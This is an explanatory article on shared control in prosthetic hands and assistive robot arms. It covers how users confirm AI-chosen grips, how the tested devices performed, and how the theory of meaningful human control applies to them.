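# Meaningful human control when the user of a prosthesis or assistive robot confirms an AI's choices

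## What does the user control in a shared-control device, and what does the AI control?

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial hand or arm with electric motors, controlled by the muscles left in the wearer's limb. Electrodes in the socket, the shell that holds the device on, record the electrical activity of those muscles (electromyography, or EMG), and a small computer turns the recording into movement. Early devices could make only a few movements, and the wearer controlled all of them. Engineers have since added cameras, touch sensors and machine learning, and some devices now select a grip automatically, while the wearer starts, corrects or stops it. This is called shared control because the user and an automatic controller both determine what the device does.

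In some shared-control devices, the AI's choice takes effect only once the user confirms it. Whether confirming gives the user meaningful control, roughly the kind that makes it fair to hold a person responsible, depends first on what the device leaves the user to decide. This varies a good deal between devices.

### Two muscle signals and many grips

*Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest motorised hand, which closes when the wearer contracts the muscles that bend the wrist and opens when the wearer contracts the muscles that straighten it. One motor drives all the fingers, and a stronger contraction gives a faster, firmer grip. The hand has only one degree of freedom, meaning one independent movement, so the wearer's two signals are enough to control it.

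Newer hands have separately moving fingers and, in some models, up to 24 preset grips, but the wearer still has two signals to control them. Heerschop, van der Sluis and Bongers (2021) say in *Transfer of mode switching performance* that the vast majority of people with multi-grip hands handle this by selecting a grip before using it. To pick up a glass, the wearer first switches the hand to a power grip, then opens and closes it. The wearer switches grips with either a co-contraction, which means tensing both muscle groups at once, briefly and hard, or a double pulse, which is two quick contractions of one group. In the experiment in *Myoelectric Control Performance of Two Degree of Freedom Hand-Wrist Prosthesis*, both signals had to stay above their thresholds for a set time between 30 and 100 milliseconds, which each subject chose.

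People find this hard to learn. Heerschop and colleagues had 20 able-bodied volunteers practise switching with their own muscle signals for 15 minutes a day over five days. The skill carried over to a real prosthetic hand worn on a splint, but not well enough for daily use. Amputees may learn at a different rate from students with intact arms, though Heerschop and colleagues add from clinical experience that many users struggle with co-contraction too.

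Each extra joint makes a prosthesis harder to control. Someone with an amputation above the elbow has to control a hand, a wrist and an elbow, usually with only the biceps and triceps, and must contract both muscles at once to switch from one to the next. Dawson, Parker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships* that users lose track of where they are in the switching order and tire of switching several times to reach the joint they want, so the list usually stops at three joints or fewer. A natural hand and arm, by comparison, have more than 20 degrees of freedom. Moving more than one joint at the same time would take at least four separate muscle sites, according to *The Need to Work Arm in Arm*, and many amputees do not have four unless a surgeon reroutes nerves to create them.

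Adding motors has therefore helped less than one might expect. Fricano and colleagues report that multi-grip hands show no statistically significant gain over single-motor hands on two standard tests of hand function, although users' satisfaction does improve over time. A survey by Salminger and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Beyond the Device* (2026), found that 44% of traumatic upper-limb amputees had rejected their prosthesis, with no significant difference in acceptance between those who lost the limb before 2006 and those who lost it after. Switching can't fully explain this, since people also give up prostheses because of weight, discomfort, missing sensation and stigma, and the editorial points to the care that providers give. But two signals are clearly too few for a hand with 24 grips, which is why engineers turned to AI.

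### Decoding a command and making a choice

One response is a pattern-recognition controller, which reads the muscles with more electrodes and a classifier, a program that sorts each pattern of muscle activity into one of several movements. The wearer trains it by producing a contraction for each movement in turn, which takes a minute or two, and repeats the training when sweat, fatigue or a shifted electrode changes the signals. Dawson and colleagues say this usually lets the wearer control two or three joints, and at best five or six, though in most clinical devices still only one at a time. Laboratory results look better but vary widely. Chen, Min and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Myoelectric Control for Prosthetic Hand Manipulation*, list one study with 99% accuracy over 40 movements and another with about 62% over 50. They also warn that such scores come mostly from steady contractions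 recorded under ideal conditions, and that the classifiers often do poorly in actual use.

All of this AI decodes decisions the wearer has already made. The wearer decides to pinch before the classifier runs, and the classifier estimates what that decision was. If the hand opens instead, the controller has misread a command. A designer could add a step in which the wearer approves the estimate, but the wearer would then be checking it against their own decision.

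A prosthetic hand with a camera can choose a grip based on the object in front of it. Suppose the wearer produces exactly the same muscle signal in front of a cup and then in front of a key. A hand that only decodes muscle signals does the same thing both times, but a hand with a camera forms a different grip for each object. Since the muscle signal was the same, the device chose the grip. The wearer might have chosen differently, so they now have a choice to confirm.

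Castellini, Artemiadis and colleagues (2014), in *Proceedings of the first workshop on Peripheral Machine Interfaces*, describe an early hand of this sort. The user wears glasses with two small cameras and looks at an object. Software separates the object from its background and estimates its shape and size. A set of rules then selects one of four grips and an opening width, and the hand takes that shape before it touches anything. The user relies on muscle signals to start the process, adjust the grip if it looks wrong, and close the hand. Thirteen able-bodied people tried the system with the prosthesis splinted to a forearm, which demonstrated that the idea works but was not a trial with amputees. Later designs replace the hand-written rules with trained networks that detect objects and predict grips.

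*HannesImitation* (2025) notes that in these designs the user still starts or finishes the grasp, by selecting the object or by commanding the hand to close. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) outlines a scheme in which vision helps determine grip type, size and orientation, while the muscle signal gives the timing. The user therefore decides what to grasp and when, and leaves much of how to grasp it to the controller. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) belongs to a newer line of work that moves all three decisions to the controller, with the stated aim of sparing the user effort.

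A device with touch sensors can also control how firmly it holds an object. In the hand that Matos, Capsi-Morales and Piazza (2025) built for *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, the user's muscle signal starts the grasp. Once the hand has contact and the user's muscles relax, an automatic controller holds the object and tightens the fingers when force sensors detect slipping. Passing the sensation to the user instead, for instance by vibration, and waiting for a response would take about one second by their estimate, and the object would have fallen by then. The controller therefore chooses how hard to squeeze without the user's confirmation, because there is no time for it.

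Inferring intention is partway between decoding and choosing. Dawson and colleagues describe adaptive switching, which keeps the old list of joints but reorders it during use. For example, the controller learns that the wearer usually wants the hand next after the elbow brings it near a table, so it moves the hand to the top of the list. The wearer still picks the joint. A further version, autonomous switching, changes joint without waiting for the wearer once confidence in the prediction is high enough, and the wearer can switch back if the guess was wrong. These controllers estimate a command that the wearer has not given yet and may never give, whereas a decoder estimates one already given. It therefore makes sense for these controllers to ask for confirmation, even though the guess is about the wearer.

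### Three layers in a powered leg

A leg prosthesis shows how much of a device's behaviour lies out of reach of any confirmation. Engineers and legal scholars, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues, in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?* (2025), describe a robotic knee and a robotic ankle whose control has three layers:

- The task layer identifies the activity, such as level walking or climbing stairs.
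- The joint layer computes in real time how much torque, or turning force, the joint should produce, so that it is as stiff or as yielding as the activity calls for. It uses a model that the engineers fitted beforehand to data from healthy people.
- The motor layer compares the torque the joint actually produces with the target and adjusts the motor current to shrink the difference.

While walking, a wearer can realistically confirm only the task. At an ordinary pace a step takes about half a second, and the joint and motor layers have to make their corrections within that time. Nobody can judge a torque value, and even a wearer who could would answer after the step was over. But a wearer can see a staircase coming and tell whether "stairs" is the right label.

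In the Italian prototypes, a human operator currently selects the task by hand, and the two lower layers then run without further human input. The engineers intend to automate task selection, which would create an AI choice for the wearer to confirm. A wearer who accepts the label "stairs" also accepts the set of joint parameters that comes with it, and can judge those parameters only by how the leg behaves on the first stair.

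### Blending and taking turns

So far the user and the controller have each had their own part of the work. They can also both drive the same movement at the same moment, and the device then needs a rule for combining their commands. The name for such a rule is arbitration. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula for blending, here with the robot's term first:

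output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

The number α ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. The commands may be speeds, forces or positions.

Suppose a robot arm is in front of two cups. The user pushes the joystick towards the left cup, commanding 10 centimetres per second, but the software has inferred that the user wants the right cup and commands 10 centimetres per second to the right. If the software's command has a weight α of 0.6 and the user's has a weight of 0.4, the arm's velocity is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2, counting rightward as positive. The arm moves right at 2 centimetres per second, away from the cup the user is steering towards. To move the arm left, the user would have to command more than 15 centimetres per second in that direction.

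In many systems, α rises with the software's confidence about the user's goal. This is sensible when the confidence is justified, but when the software is confident and wrong, the user has the least control just when they need it. A well-built system reduces this problem by treating the user's continued push to the left as new evidence about the goal and lowering its confidence. The speed of this adjustment matters more to the user than the formula does.

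When the user and the controller take turns, control passes between them at definite points, so α in effect jumps between 0 and 1. Each handover is a natural place for a confirmation. For example, the controller shapes the hand, and the hand closes only when the user gives a signal. Blending has no such point, because the user's influence is continuous but partial, and there is no proposal to accept or refuse. The arm may make a movement that neither party commanded. Farhadi and colleagues also describe parallel control, where each party controls separate degrees of freedom. Camera-equipped hands combine this with turn-taking, since the wearer carries the hand to the object while the controller shapes the fingers.

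Other assistive devices also share control in these ways. Jain and Argall, in work that Farhadi and colleagues list, blended a robot arm's commands with those of a person using a joystick or a sip-and-puff switch, a tube the user blows into or sucks on. A shared-control wheelchair follows its driver's joystick but corrects the path around door frames and obstacles. A brain-controlled arm takes its commands from recordings of brain activity, which are often so noisy that software has to supply much of the reaching movement.

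### A tool or a partner

Dawson, Pilarski and their co-authors propose treating the user and a prosthesis that learns and predicts as partners in joint action. They think such devices no longer fit the traditional picture of a prosthesis as a tool, like a pair of pliers, where a broken glass means that either the user handled the tool badly or the tool was faulty. Joint action is the psychologists' term for two or more individuals coordinating their actions in space and time to change something around them, as when two people carry a table. In this partnership, the user supplies signals and brings the arm into position, while the machine interprets the signals and selects the motors.

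Under the proposal's criteria, partners in joint action represent their own task and the shared goal, monitor what is going on, predict each other's actions, and aid coordination, for example by signalling. Dawson, Parker and colleagues rated three controllers on each criterion in a 2022 preprint. Conventional two-signal control fails on representation and prediction, so it counts as a tool rather than a partner. Pattern recognition and adaptive switching pass on predicting the user, but are rated with a question mark on representing their own task and the shared goal.

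Whether a controller represents the user's goal depends largely on how the goal is described. A muscle classifier may represent "move to this position", but it has no information about the object the user is reaching for, and none of the three controllers comes close to representing "fold this towel". The paper's ratings are its authors' consensus after studying the designs, not experimental results, and the authors care less about the verdict than about what it suggests for design.

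When a prosthetic hand chooses its own grip, calling it either a tool or a partner leaves something out. If the hand is a tool, the grip counts as the user's act, much as a gear change in an automatic car counts as part of driving, but this ignores the fact that the user never picked the grip. If the hand is a partner, the grip is the machine's contribution, and the reach and the go-ahead are the user's. But a prosthetic hand can't explain why it let go or take the blame, as a person helping to carry a table could. Farhadi and colleagues prefer to call the human the team's leader, who sets the goal, watches the system and steps in when it goes wrong. That keeps a person nominally in charge, but it also gives the wearer a supervising job, when much of the point of the AI was to leave the wearer with less to attend to.

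Dawson and colleagues found that in conventional control and in adaptive switching, the device signals to the user when it has switched, but the user sends no explicit coordinating signal back. One of their suggestions is to let users tell a pattern-recognition controller whether its prediction was correct. Confirming an AI's choice sends a similar signal. Viewing the device as a partner rather than a tool makes that confirmation a reply to a proposal, not just another control input. How informed the reply can be is limited by how well the user understands what the controller has proposed.

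## How does an AI's choice become a movement, and where does the user confirm it?

A prosthetic hand that chooses its own grip goes through roughly the same steps each time. Its camera takes a picture, and software identifies what is in front of the hand, generates possible grasps and ranks them. Motors then carry out the top-ranked grasp. The user's signal can come at almost any point in this sequence. Users can judge the device's choice if it has already been shown to them, but if they signal earlier, they are agreeing to something the software has not yet worked out.

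### A hand that shows its choice first

*Semi-Autonomous Control of Prosthetic Hands Based on Multimodal Sensing, Human Grasp Demonstration* (Starke, Weiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand that waits for the user's approval before it moves. The hand has a camera and a distance sensor in the palm, a motion sensor that registers tilting and shaking, and a small colour display on the back. The user needs only one muscle signal, which can be any contraction the electrodes can detect.

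When the user points the palm at an object and tenses the muscle, the camera takes a picture. In 115 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability that the picture shows each of 13 household objects. The display then shows the name of the most probable one. In earlier tests the network named 96.5% of objects correctly, but the system is meant for single objects standing apart from others.

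For most objects the hand stores two grasps, one from the top and one from the side. It suggests the top grasp when the user holds it level and the side grasp when the user tilts it by more than 15 degrees. The suggestion appears on the display and changes as the arm moves, so the user can correct it by tilting the forearm. If the object's name is wrong, the user shakes the hand and the next most probable object appears. After three rejections the user can take a new picture. When both the object and the direction are right, the user accepts them with a second muscle contraction.

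The hand stays still until the user accepts the suggestion, and the user has no deadline. On average, the correct name appeared 1.6 seconds after the first contraction, including the time users spent rejecting wrong names. Getting the right grasp direction took another 0.7 seconds, and reading and accepting the suggestion took 1.3 seconds. Together, these steps took 3.6 of the roughly 8 or 9 seconds needed for the whole grasp.

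The second contraction also sets the path of the fingers, the rotation of the wrist and the force of the grip, none of which the display shows. The researchers derived the finger paths from recordings of five people grasping objects by hand, and the force depends on the weight and fragility stored for each object. A user who accepts the wrong name therefore also accepts a force meant for a different object.

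After the user accepts the AI's choice, the fingers and wrist move into position while the user reaches. The fingers close automatically once the distance sensor detects that the object is close enough. The user still decides where the arm goes and can abort at any time by shaking the hand. Shaking works well enough during the reach, but it is an awkward way to stop a hand that is already closing around a full cup.

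Starke and colleagues tried the system on 20 able-bodied people, who wore the prosthesis strapped below their own hand and had one minute to practise. The median grasp took 8.4 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds with conventional two-signal control. The median rating of physical demand fell from 85 to 25 on a 100-point scale. Participants rated their feeling of control about the same in both conditions (62.5 and 60 points), although the automatic system made many more of the decisions.

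In a variant of the system, the fingers closed along the stored path while the user kept the muscle tense, and paused when the user relaxed it. The user could therefore stop the hand without learning another signal. But tensing the muscle also shifted the hand, and participants needed 2.1 attempts on average to lift a thin tube of fizzy tablets from the top. Still, all participants managed 8 of the 16 grasps at the first attempt with this variant, and only 5 with automatic closing. Most participants nevertheless preferred automatic closing.

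### A hand that chooses during the reach

Stracquadanio, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Your Own Grasp Generator*, put the user's signal at the start. Their system runs on the Hannes hand, an Italian prosthesis with a motorised wrist and, in this version, a camera in the palm. The user aims the palm at an object and tenses two opposing muscles at once. The rest is automatic, apart from the reach itself:

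1. A neural network estimates from a single picture how far away each point in the scene is, and the software builds a three-dimensional model from the estimates.
2. A second network, originally made for robot grippers, generates many possible grasps on that model.
3. As the user reaches, the software tracks the hand's position from the moving camera image and looks for the grasp closest to it.
4. When the hand comes within a set distance of that grasp, for example 5 centimetres, the wrist turns to match it. Two seconds later the fingers close.

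The user can influence the choice by the way they reach. For example, moving towards a mug's handle makes a grasp on the handle more likely, provided the software has generated one. But Stracquadanio and colleagues describe no step that shows the user the possible grasps. The user first learns which one the software has picked when the wrist turns, and then has two seconds before the fingers close. The researchers chose this delay to give the user time to bring the hand around the object. They describe no signal for cancelling the grasp during it, so the obvious remedy is to move the arm away.

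Most of the grasps that the software proposed for the mug went across the outside, which is wider than the Hannes hand can open. The researchers had expected it to propose grasps on the handle or the rim. Ten able-bodied people succeeded in 58% of their attempts on the mug, compared with 71% over all five objects. They had started the system correctly and aimed at the right object, but had no way of knowing that the hand could not make the chosen grasp.

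Three amputees also tried the system and compared it with switching between joints by hand:

| Control | Successful grasps | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic choice of grasp | 84% | 17.0 s |
| Switching joints with a muscle signal | 87% | 24.4 s |
| Switching joints with a button in the other hand | 97% | 19.8 s |

Stracquadanio and colleagues conclude that their system makes grasping faster and preserves the success rate. The results support the claim about speed better than the one about success, since the button gave clearly more successful grasps. Neither comparison is firm, because only three people took part and their manual controls differed. One used the muscle signal throughout, another used the button, and the third switched from one to the other after 12 of 30 attempts. A button also occupies the user's other hand, so it is poorly suited to daily life.

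### Selecting by looking

Some people cannot move their arms at all but can still move their eyes. Eye-tracking glasses let them control a robot arm by looking at objects. The software treats an object as selected once the user's gaze has rested on it for a set time, called the dwell time.

Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues tested this idea before building the software, in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2026). They ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automatic system. Twenty-four people without motor impairments sat in front of a robot arm and looked at the object they wanted it to use. An experimenter behind them watched their gaze on a screen and started a prepared movement. The arm reacted within one to five seconds, and participants first learned what they had selected when it moved.

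The dwell time is hard to set. In the recordings, about 70% of the selections would have worked with a half-second threshold. The figure was 92% for a cup but only 38% for a small piece of food close to the participant, partly because the glasses measured gaze less accurately when people looked down. A shorter threshold would catch more selections, but it would also turn casual glances into commands, which researchers call the Midas touch problem. This makes confirmation by gaze especially difficult, because a user who looks at an object to check it may select it by doing so.

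One participant was afraid of triggering the wrong action by looking at the wrong object. Two others did not know whether the arm would stop if they looked away. The researchers plan to add a check before the arm starts moving, but the version they tested had none. They also surveyed 34 people who saw the system only on video, including 14 with severe motor disabilities. Half thought that they or the person they cared for could use it, three thought they could not, and the rest did not answer.

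Gaze also leaves the task unclear. Someone who looks at a cup may want to drink from it, fill it or move it. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026) addresses this with small pictures stuck on the objects. Looking at the "Drink" picture on a cup selects both the cup and the task. The user hears one sound when the software registers the selection and another when it sends the command to the robot. Between the two sounds, the software has to find the same cup in the image from the robot's camera.

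Under ideal conditions, the software passed on the right object and task in 97.1% of 74 selections, and took 260 milliseconds on average. Users of the Karlsruhe hand needed 1.3 seconds to read and accept a suggestion, so 260 milliseconds is too short for a user to check a selection and cancel it. The user would have to stop the robot after it had received the command.

In a harder test, the user faced away from the objects in front of the robot. The software should have sent nothing, since the selected object was outside the robot camera's view, but it sent a command in 45 of 95 selections. In real use, the arm might then reach for something the user had not looked at. The only participant was a member of the research team, and no robot moved, so the results describe the software's reliability and not how users would cope with it.

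### Which errors could the user notice in time?

A user can catch a mistake before the hand moves only if the device shows the AI's choice and the mistake is big enough to see. *Using Visual Language Models to Control Bionic Hands* (Karaali, Farag and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what the mistakes look like. It tests vision-language models, AI systems that take in images and text and answer in text. One such model could replace the separate programs that now recognise an object and plan the grasp.

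Karaali and colleagues took 34 photographs of common objects, each from the viewpoint of an approaching prosthesis, and gave them to eight models: three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, two of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Mistral Medium 3. For each photograph, the model had to name and measure the object and specify a grasp. The table gives the range from the best model to the worst. The researchers did not test any users, so the last column is an inference from what a display could show.

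| The model's choice | Error | Could a user notice before the hand moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the object | 3–18% wrong | Yes, if the device shows or speaks the name |
| Type of grip | 9–56% wrong | Yes, if the device shows the grip and the user knows which one suits the object |
| Rotation of the hand | 13–48 degrees off on average | Large errors only, and only with a picture of the planned position |
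| Width of the opening | 6–16 mm off on average | Hardly |
| Number of fingers | 0.5–0.9 fingers off on average | Yes, if the device shows it, though the user may not know the right number |

The models were much better at recognising objects than at deciding how to hold them. They had to choose between a palmar grip, as for a bottle, and a lateral grip, as for a key. The palmar grip was right for 26 of the 34 objects, so a program that always answered "palmar" would have been right at least 76% of the time. Gemma 3 was right 44% of the time and Mistral Medium 59%. Some of these errors were mild, since a hand can often pick up a marker with either grip. The test was also made easier by showing one well-lit object in each picture. Companies have released newer models since, and none of the eight tested had any special training for prostheses, so the error rates show what models found difficult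 in 2025, not what a model could achieve now.

This pattern is a problem for confirmation because an object's name is the easiest thing to display and also what the models most often got right. A user who accepts the word "mug" has checked very little about the grasp. A display that correctly named the mug would not have fixed the Hannes hand's trouble with it.

Users can deal with some of these errors without noticing them in advance. Karaali and colleagues point out that a wearer can make up for a wrongly rotated hand by turning the arm from the shoulder. If the hand opens too wide, the wearer keeps closing it, whereas a hand that opens too little has to open again before it can grasp. This only helps if the wearer controls the closing. If the hand closes by itself, the wearer has to notice the problem and react before the fingers reach the object.

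A prosthetic hand can also show its choice by moving. If it forms the planned grip while still some distance from the object, the wearer can see the rotation, the opening and the fingers together, without a display. Starke and colleagues describe an earlier system by Hao and colleagues that works this way. The user traces the object's outline with their eyes, the hand forms a grip, and the user closes it with a muscle signal once the grip looks right. The user checks the grip after the hand has moved but before it has touched anything, which is early enough for most everyday objects.

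Delay is another obstacle, since the models took between 2.6 and 9.4 seconds to answer. Karaali and colleagues think two or three seconds might be tolerable if the user is reaching in the meantime, but seven to nine would frustrate people. Using the reaching time to wait for the answer also leaves less time to show it. If the answer arrives as the hand reaches the object, the user has to judge it immediately or stop and wait.

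### Four uses of one muscle signal

Suppose the wearer of a prosthesis holds the hand near a mug and tenses the forearm for half a second. The electrodes record the same signal whatever the software does with it. Depending on the design, that one contraction can have four different effects:

- It can choose from several options. The hand presents its possible grips one after another, and the wearer tenses the muscle when the right one comes up.
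- It can accept a single option, as the second contraction does on the Karlsruhe hand. The wearer rejects the option by withholding the contraction or by giving some other signal, such as a shake.
- It can start a movement whose details are hidden from the wearer, as on the Hannes hand, where the software works out the grasp only after the signal.
- It can stop a movement already under way. The fingers begin to close by themselves, and the contraction halts them.

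Choosing from several options gives the user the most say, but it takes time. Starke and colleagues describe a system by Gonzalez-Vargas and colleagues that presents possible grips through electrical stimulation of the skin, and the user picks one with a single command. The system detects the user's intention from forearm movements, but a muscle contraction would work just as well. Choosing a grip this way was faster than controlling every joint directly for three of the four grips. But if a hand with 24 grips presented each one for a second, and all were equally likely, the user would wait 12.5 seconds on average for the right one, which is longer than a whole grasp took on the Karlsruhe hand.

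A screen can show all the options at once. *MIHRaGe* (Baptista, Gerszberg and colleagues, 2025) projects a menu of PICK, MOVE and CANCEL onto the work surface of a gaze-controlled robot arm. According to *RaycastGrasp* (2025), which lists PLACE as a fourth option, the menu appears when the user's gaze rests on a point. The first look only opens the menu, which reduces the Midas touch problem but adds a step.

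Ranking the options also saves time. The Karlsruhe hand shows the most probable object first and moves down the list only if the user rejects it. When the first guess is right, as it usually is, the user considers one suggestion instead of 13. But because the user sees that suggestion before any alternative, they may accept it without asking what else was on the list.

*A Semi-Autonomous Hierarchical Control Framework for Prosthetic Hands Inspired by Dual Streams* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prosthetic hand that the user stops mainly by looking away. A camera on the user's head recognises an object, and the hand forms a suitable grip without waiting for approval. If the user looks away and the object leaves the camera's view, the software treats this as giving up and returns the hand to its resting state. Once the hand is close enough to grasp, looking away no longer has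 this effect. The software blocks a direct return to the resting state at that stage for the user's safety, but the user can still give a voice command in an emergency. The user's muscle signal sets the force of the grip. Two participants in the robot arm study were unsure about the same rule, that looking away stops the device only until it reaches the object. Users can't guess this rule from the device's appearance, so someone has to teach it to them.

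With a signal that stops a movement, unlike the other three, the hand goes ahead if the user does nothing, rather than waiting for approval. This matters a great deal for muscle signals, which electrodes sometimes miss. If they miss an acceptance, the user loses a second and tries again, but if they miss a veto, the hand closes anyway. It also closes if the user is too distracted or too slow to veto the movement.

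A device can also use the same signal for different purposes within a single grasp. On the Karlsruhe hand, the user's first contraction takes a picture, the second accepts the suggestion, and a later one releases the object. *HannesImitation* presents a hand that closes without waiting for a signal, but it also describes an earlier controller for the Hannes wrist. In that controller, the camera guides the wrist during the reach, a muscle signal then makes the software choose between a top and a side grasp, and the user closes the fingers with a further signal. The user gives the first signal without knowing what the software will choose, but by the second they have seen the wrist turn and can tell whether the choice was right. A recording of the muscle alone would not show this difference in what the user knew.

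## What makes human control meaningful, and can a confirmation provide it?

When a prosthesis wearer contracts a muscle to confirm a grasp, they may be making an informed choice or agreeing to a grasp they have never seen. People who study automated weapons have debated a similar distinction for over a decade, and the term *meaningful human control* comes from that debate. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined it in 2013 when he called on the UK government to regulate weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. He wanted a person to have meaningful control over each individual attack.

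Critics of these weapons feared that robots would fail to tell civilians from soldiers, and some thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. They also foresaw that if a machine killed the wrong person, there might be nobody to fairly blame, a problem called the responsibility gap. States have discussed the matter at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. According to Wood (2026), negotiators there now speak of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older term too political. Researchers have kept the older term and extended it to cars, surgical robots and medical diagnosis.

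Token involvement doesn't count as meaningful control. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. Such an operator takes part in every attack but has too little information, or too few options, to influence it.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew up a scale for weapons with five ways to divide the work between human and machine, one of which is confirmation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, use a slightly modified version. The last column adds the nearest equivalent for a prosthetic hand, a comparison they do not make.

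| Level | Weapon | Prosthetic hand |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The wearer selects the grip and closes the hand |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses one | The hand presents several grips and the wearer picks one |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | The hand proposes one grip and waits for confirmation |
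| L4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can abort | The hand closes by itself unless the wearer vetoes it |
| L5 | A program acts on goals that people set beforehand | The wearer starts the grasp and the software works out the rest |

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to keep a malfunction from causing harm, make sure the law can hold someone responsible, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to a moral agent. They generally advise against L3, in which a person only approves or rejects a program's choices, because that person easily comes to trust the choices too much. They would allow it in some cases, such as a planned attack, where people have already made the main decision and the approver checks whether anything has changed.

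For a prosthesis, this suggests that confirmation works best when the wearer already knows how they want to hold the cup and only checks that the hand has chosen that grip. It works worst when the wearer hasn't thought about how to hold the cup until the hand proposes a grip.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied the theory that much later work builds on. They start from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may stay indoors despite knowing that they ought to go out and help a person in the street, so their behaviour fails to respond to a reason they accept. A victim of brainwashing acts for reasons, but they are someone else's.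 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and so apply both requirements to people and machines together.

The requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change appropriately when those reasons, or the relevant facts, changed. A system can fail this condition even if it has made no mistakes so far. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

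Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. It also gives a useful test for a confirmation:

- If the proposed grasp were wrong, the user would not confirm it.
- If the proposed grasp were right, the user would confirm it.

Someone who confirms every proposal fails this test even on a day when every proposal happens to be right, because they would have confirmed a wrong one too. Nobody passes it perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system only needs to be reasonably reliable for its purpose, though they don't specify how reliable that is.

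The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose a prosthetic hand often misjudges glass cups. Its engineers know this but think the wearer is responsible for spills. The wearer expects to be blamed for spills but has never heard about the problem with glass. The condition isn't met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

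Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for having started to drink. Similarly, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

Whether a device tracks the facts for its users can depend on what they know about it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high. A crew that knows this can rely on the gauge, but a new crew can't. Likewise, a wearer may learn over several months that their prosthetic hand always aims a little to the left of a handle, and correct for it without thinking. If a software update then removes the error, the same correction will send the hand too far to the right.

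### Immediate and distant reasons

Tracking leaves open whose reasons the system should respond to. They may be those of the user, the designers or the legislators, and even one person's reasons can conflict. In 2019 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale for ordering them, which Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis that Mecacci supervised, explains with the example of a door. Wanting to lock the door is a proximal reason: it is immediate and leaves little doubt about what to do. Not wanting burglars in the house is a distal reason, which is more general and affects behaviour through reasons like the wish to lock the door. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also gave two rules that a system might follow:

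1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

A system that follows these rules can ignore its user's command and still count as being under meaningful human control. Suppose someone is carrying hot tea in a prosthetic hand and the electrodes pick up an "open" signal. The wearer's distal reason is to avoid scalding anyone, so under these rules the hand should keep hold of the cup. Holding on is sensible if the signal came from a stray contraction, but bad if the cup has cracked and the wearer is trying to drop it in the sink before it leaks over their legs.

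The hand would need to detect which of these had happened, and it usually can't. In practice, its designers have to guess in advance what most wearers would want. Even a good guess gives the designers' judgement priority over the wearer's command at that moment. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the rules only as a hypothetical example, but the example shows that the theory doesn't guarantee that a user's command will prevail.

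### From theory to design

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. The examples from prosthetics are added here to show how each would apply:

- The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, which covers where it ought to operate as well as where it can. A prosthetic hand can close around a child's wrist, but its designers may decide that it ought never to do so automatically.
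- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits. If the wearer thinks the hand is waiting for a signal while the hand is about to close by itself, they don't.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Clear links connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. For example, a hand could record which proposal the wearer saw before confirming it.

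Whether a confirmation gives meaningful control depends most on the match between responsibility, authority and ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt Flemisch and colleagues' rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes having the time and tools to act. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but has little ability to do so if the car warns them at the last second. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but has little control if they merely sign off the AI's recommendations. The wearer of the Karlsruhe hand is in a similar position if they have to shake it to abort a grasp on a full cup.

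Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews work on weapons, automated driving and health care and arrives at nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others ask designers to:

- distinguish people close to a system's operation from those further away
- consider the system as a whole
- use the concept both in design and in evaluation
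- keep improving the machine and the people who use it
- involve everyone with a stake in the system
- make the roles of human and machine explicit
- build in redundancy

Calvert notes that the theory has not included redundancy so far. In a prosthesis, redundancy could be a limit on grip force that still applies after the wearer confirms something dangerous.

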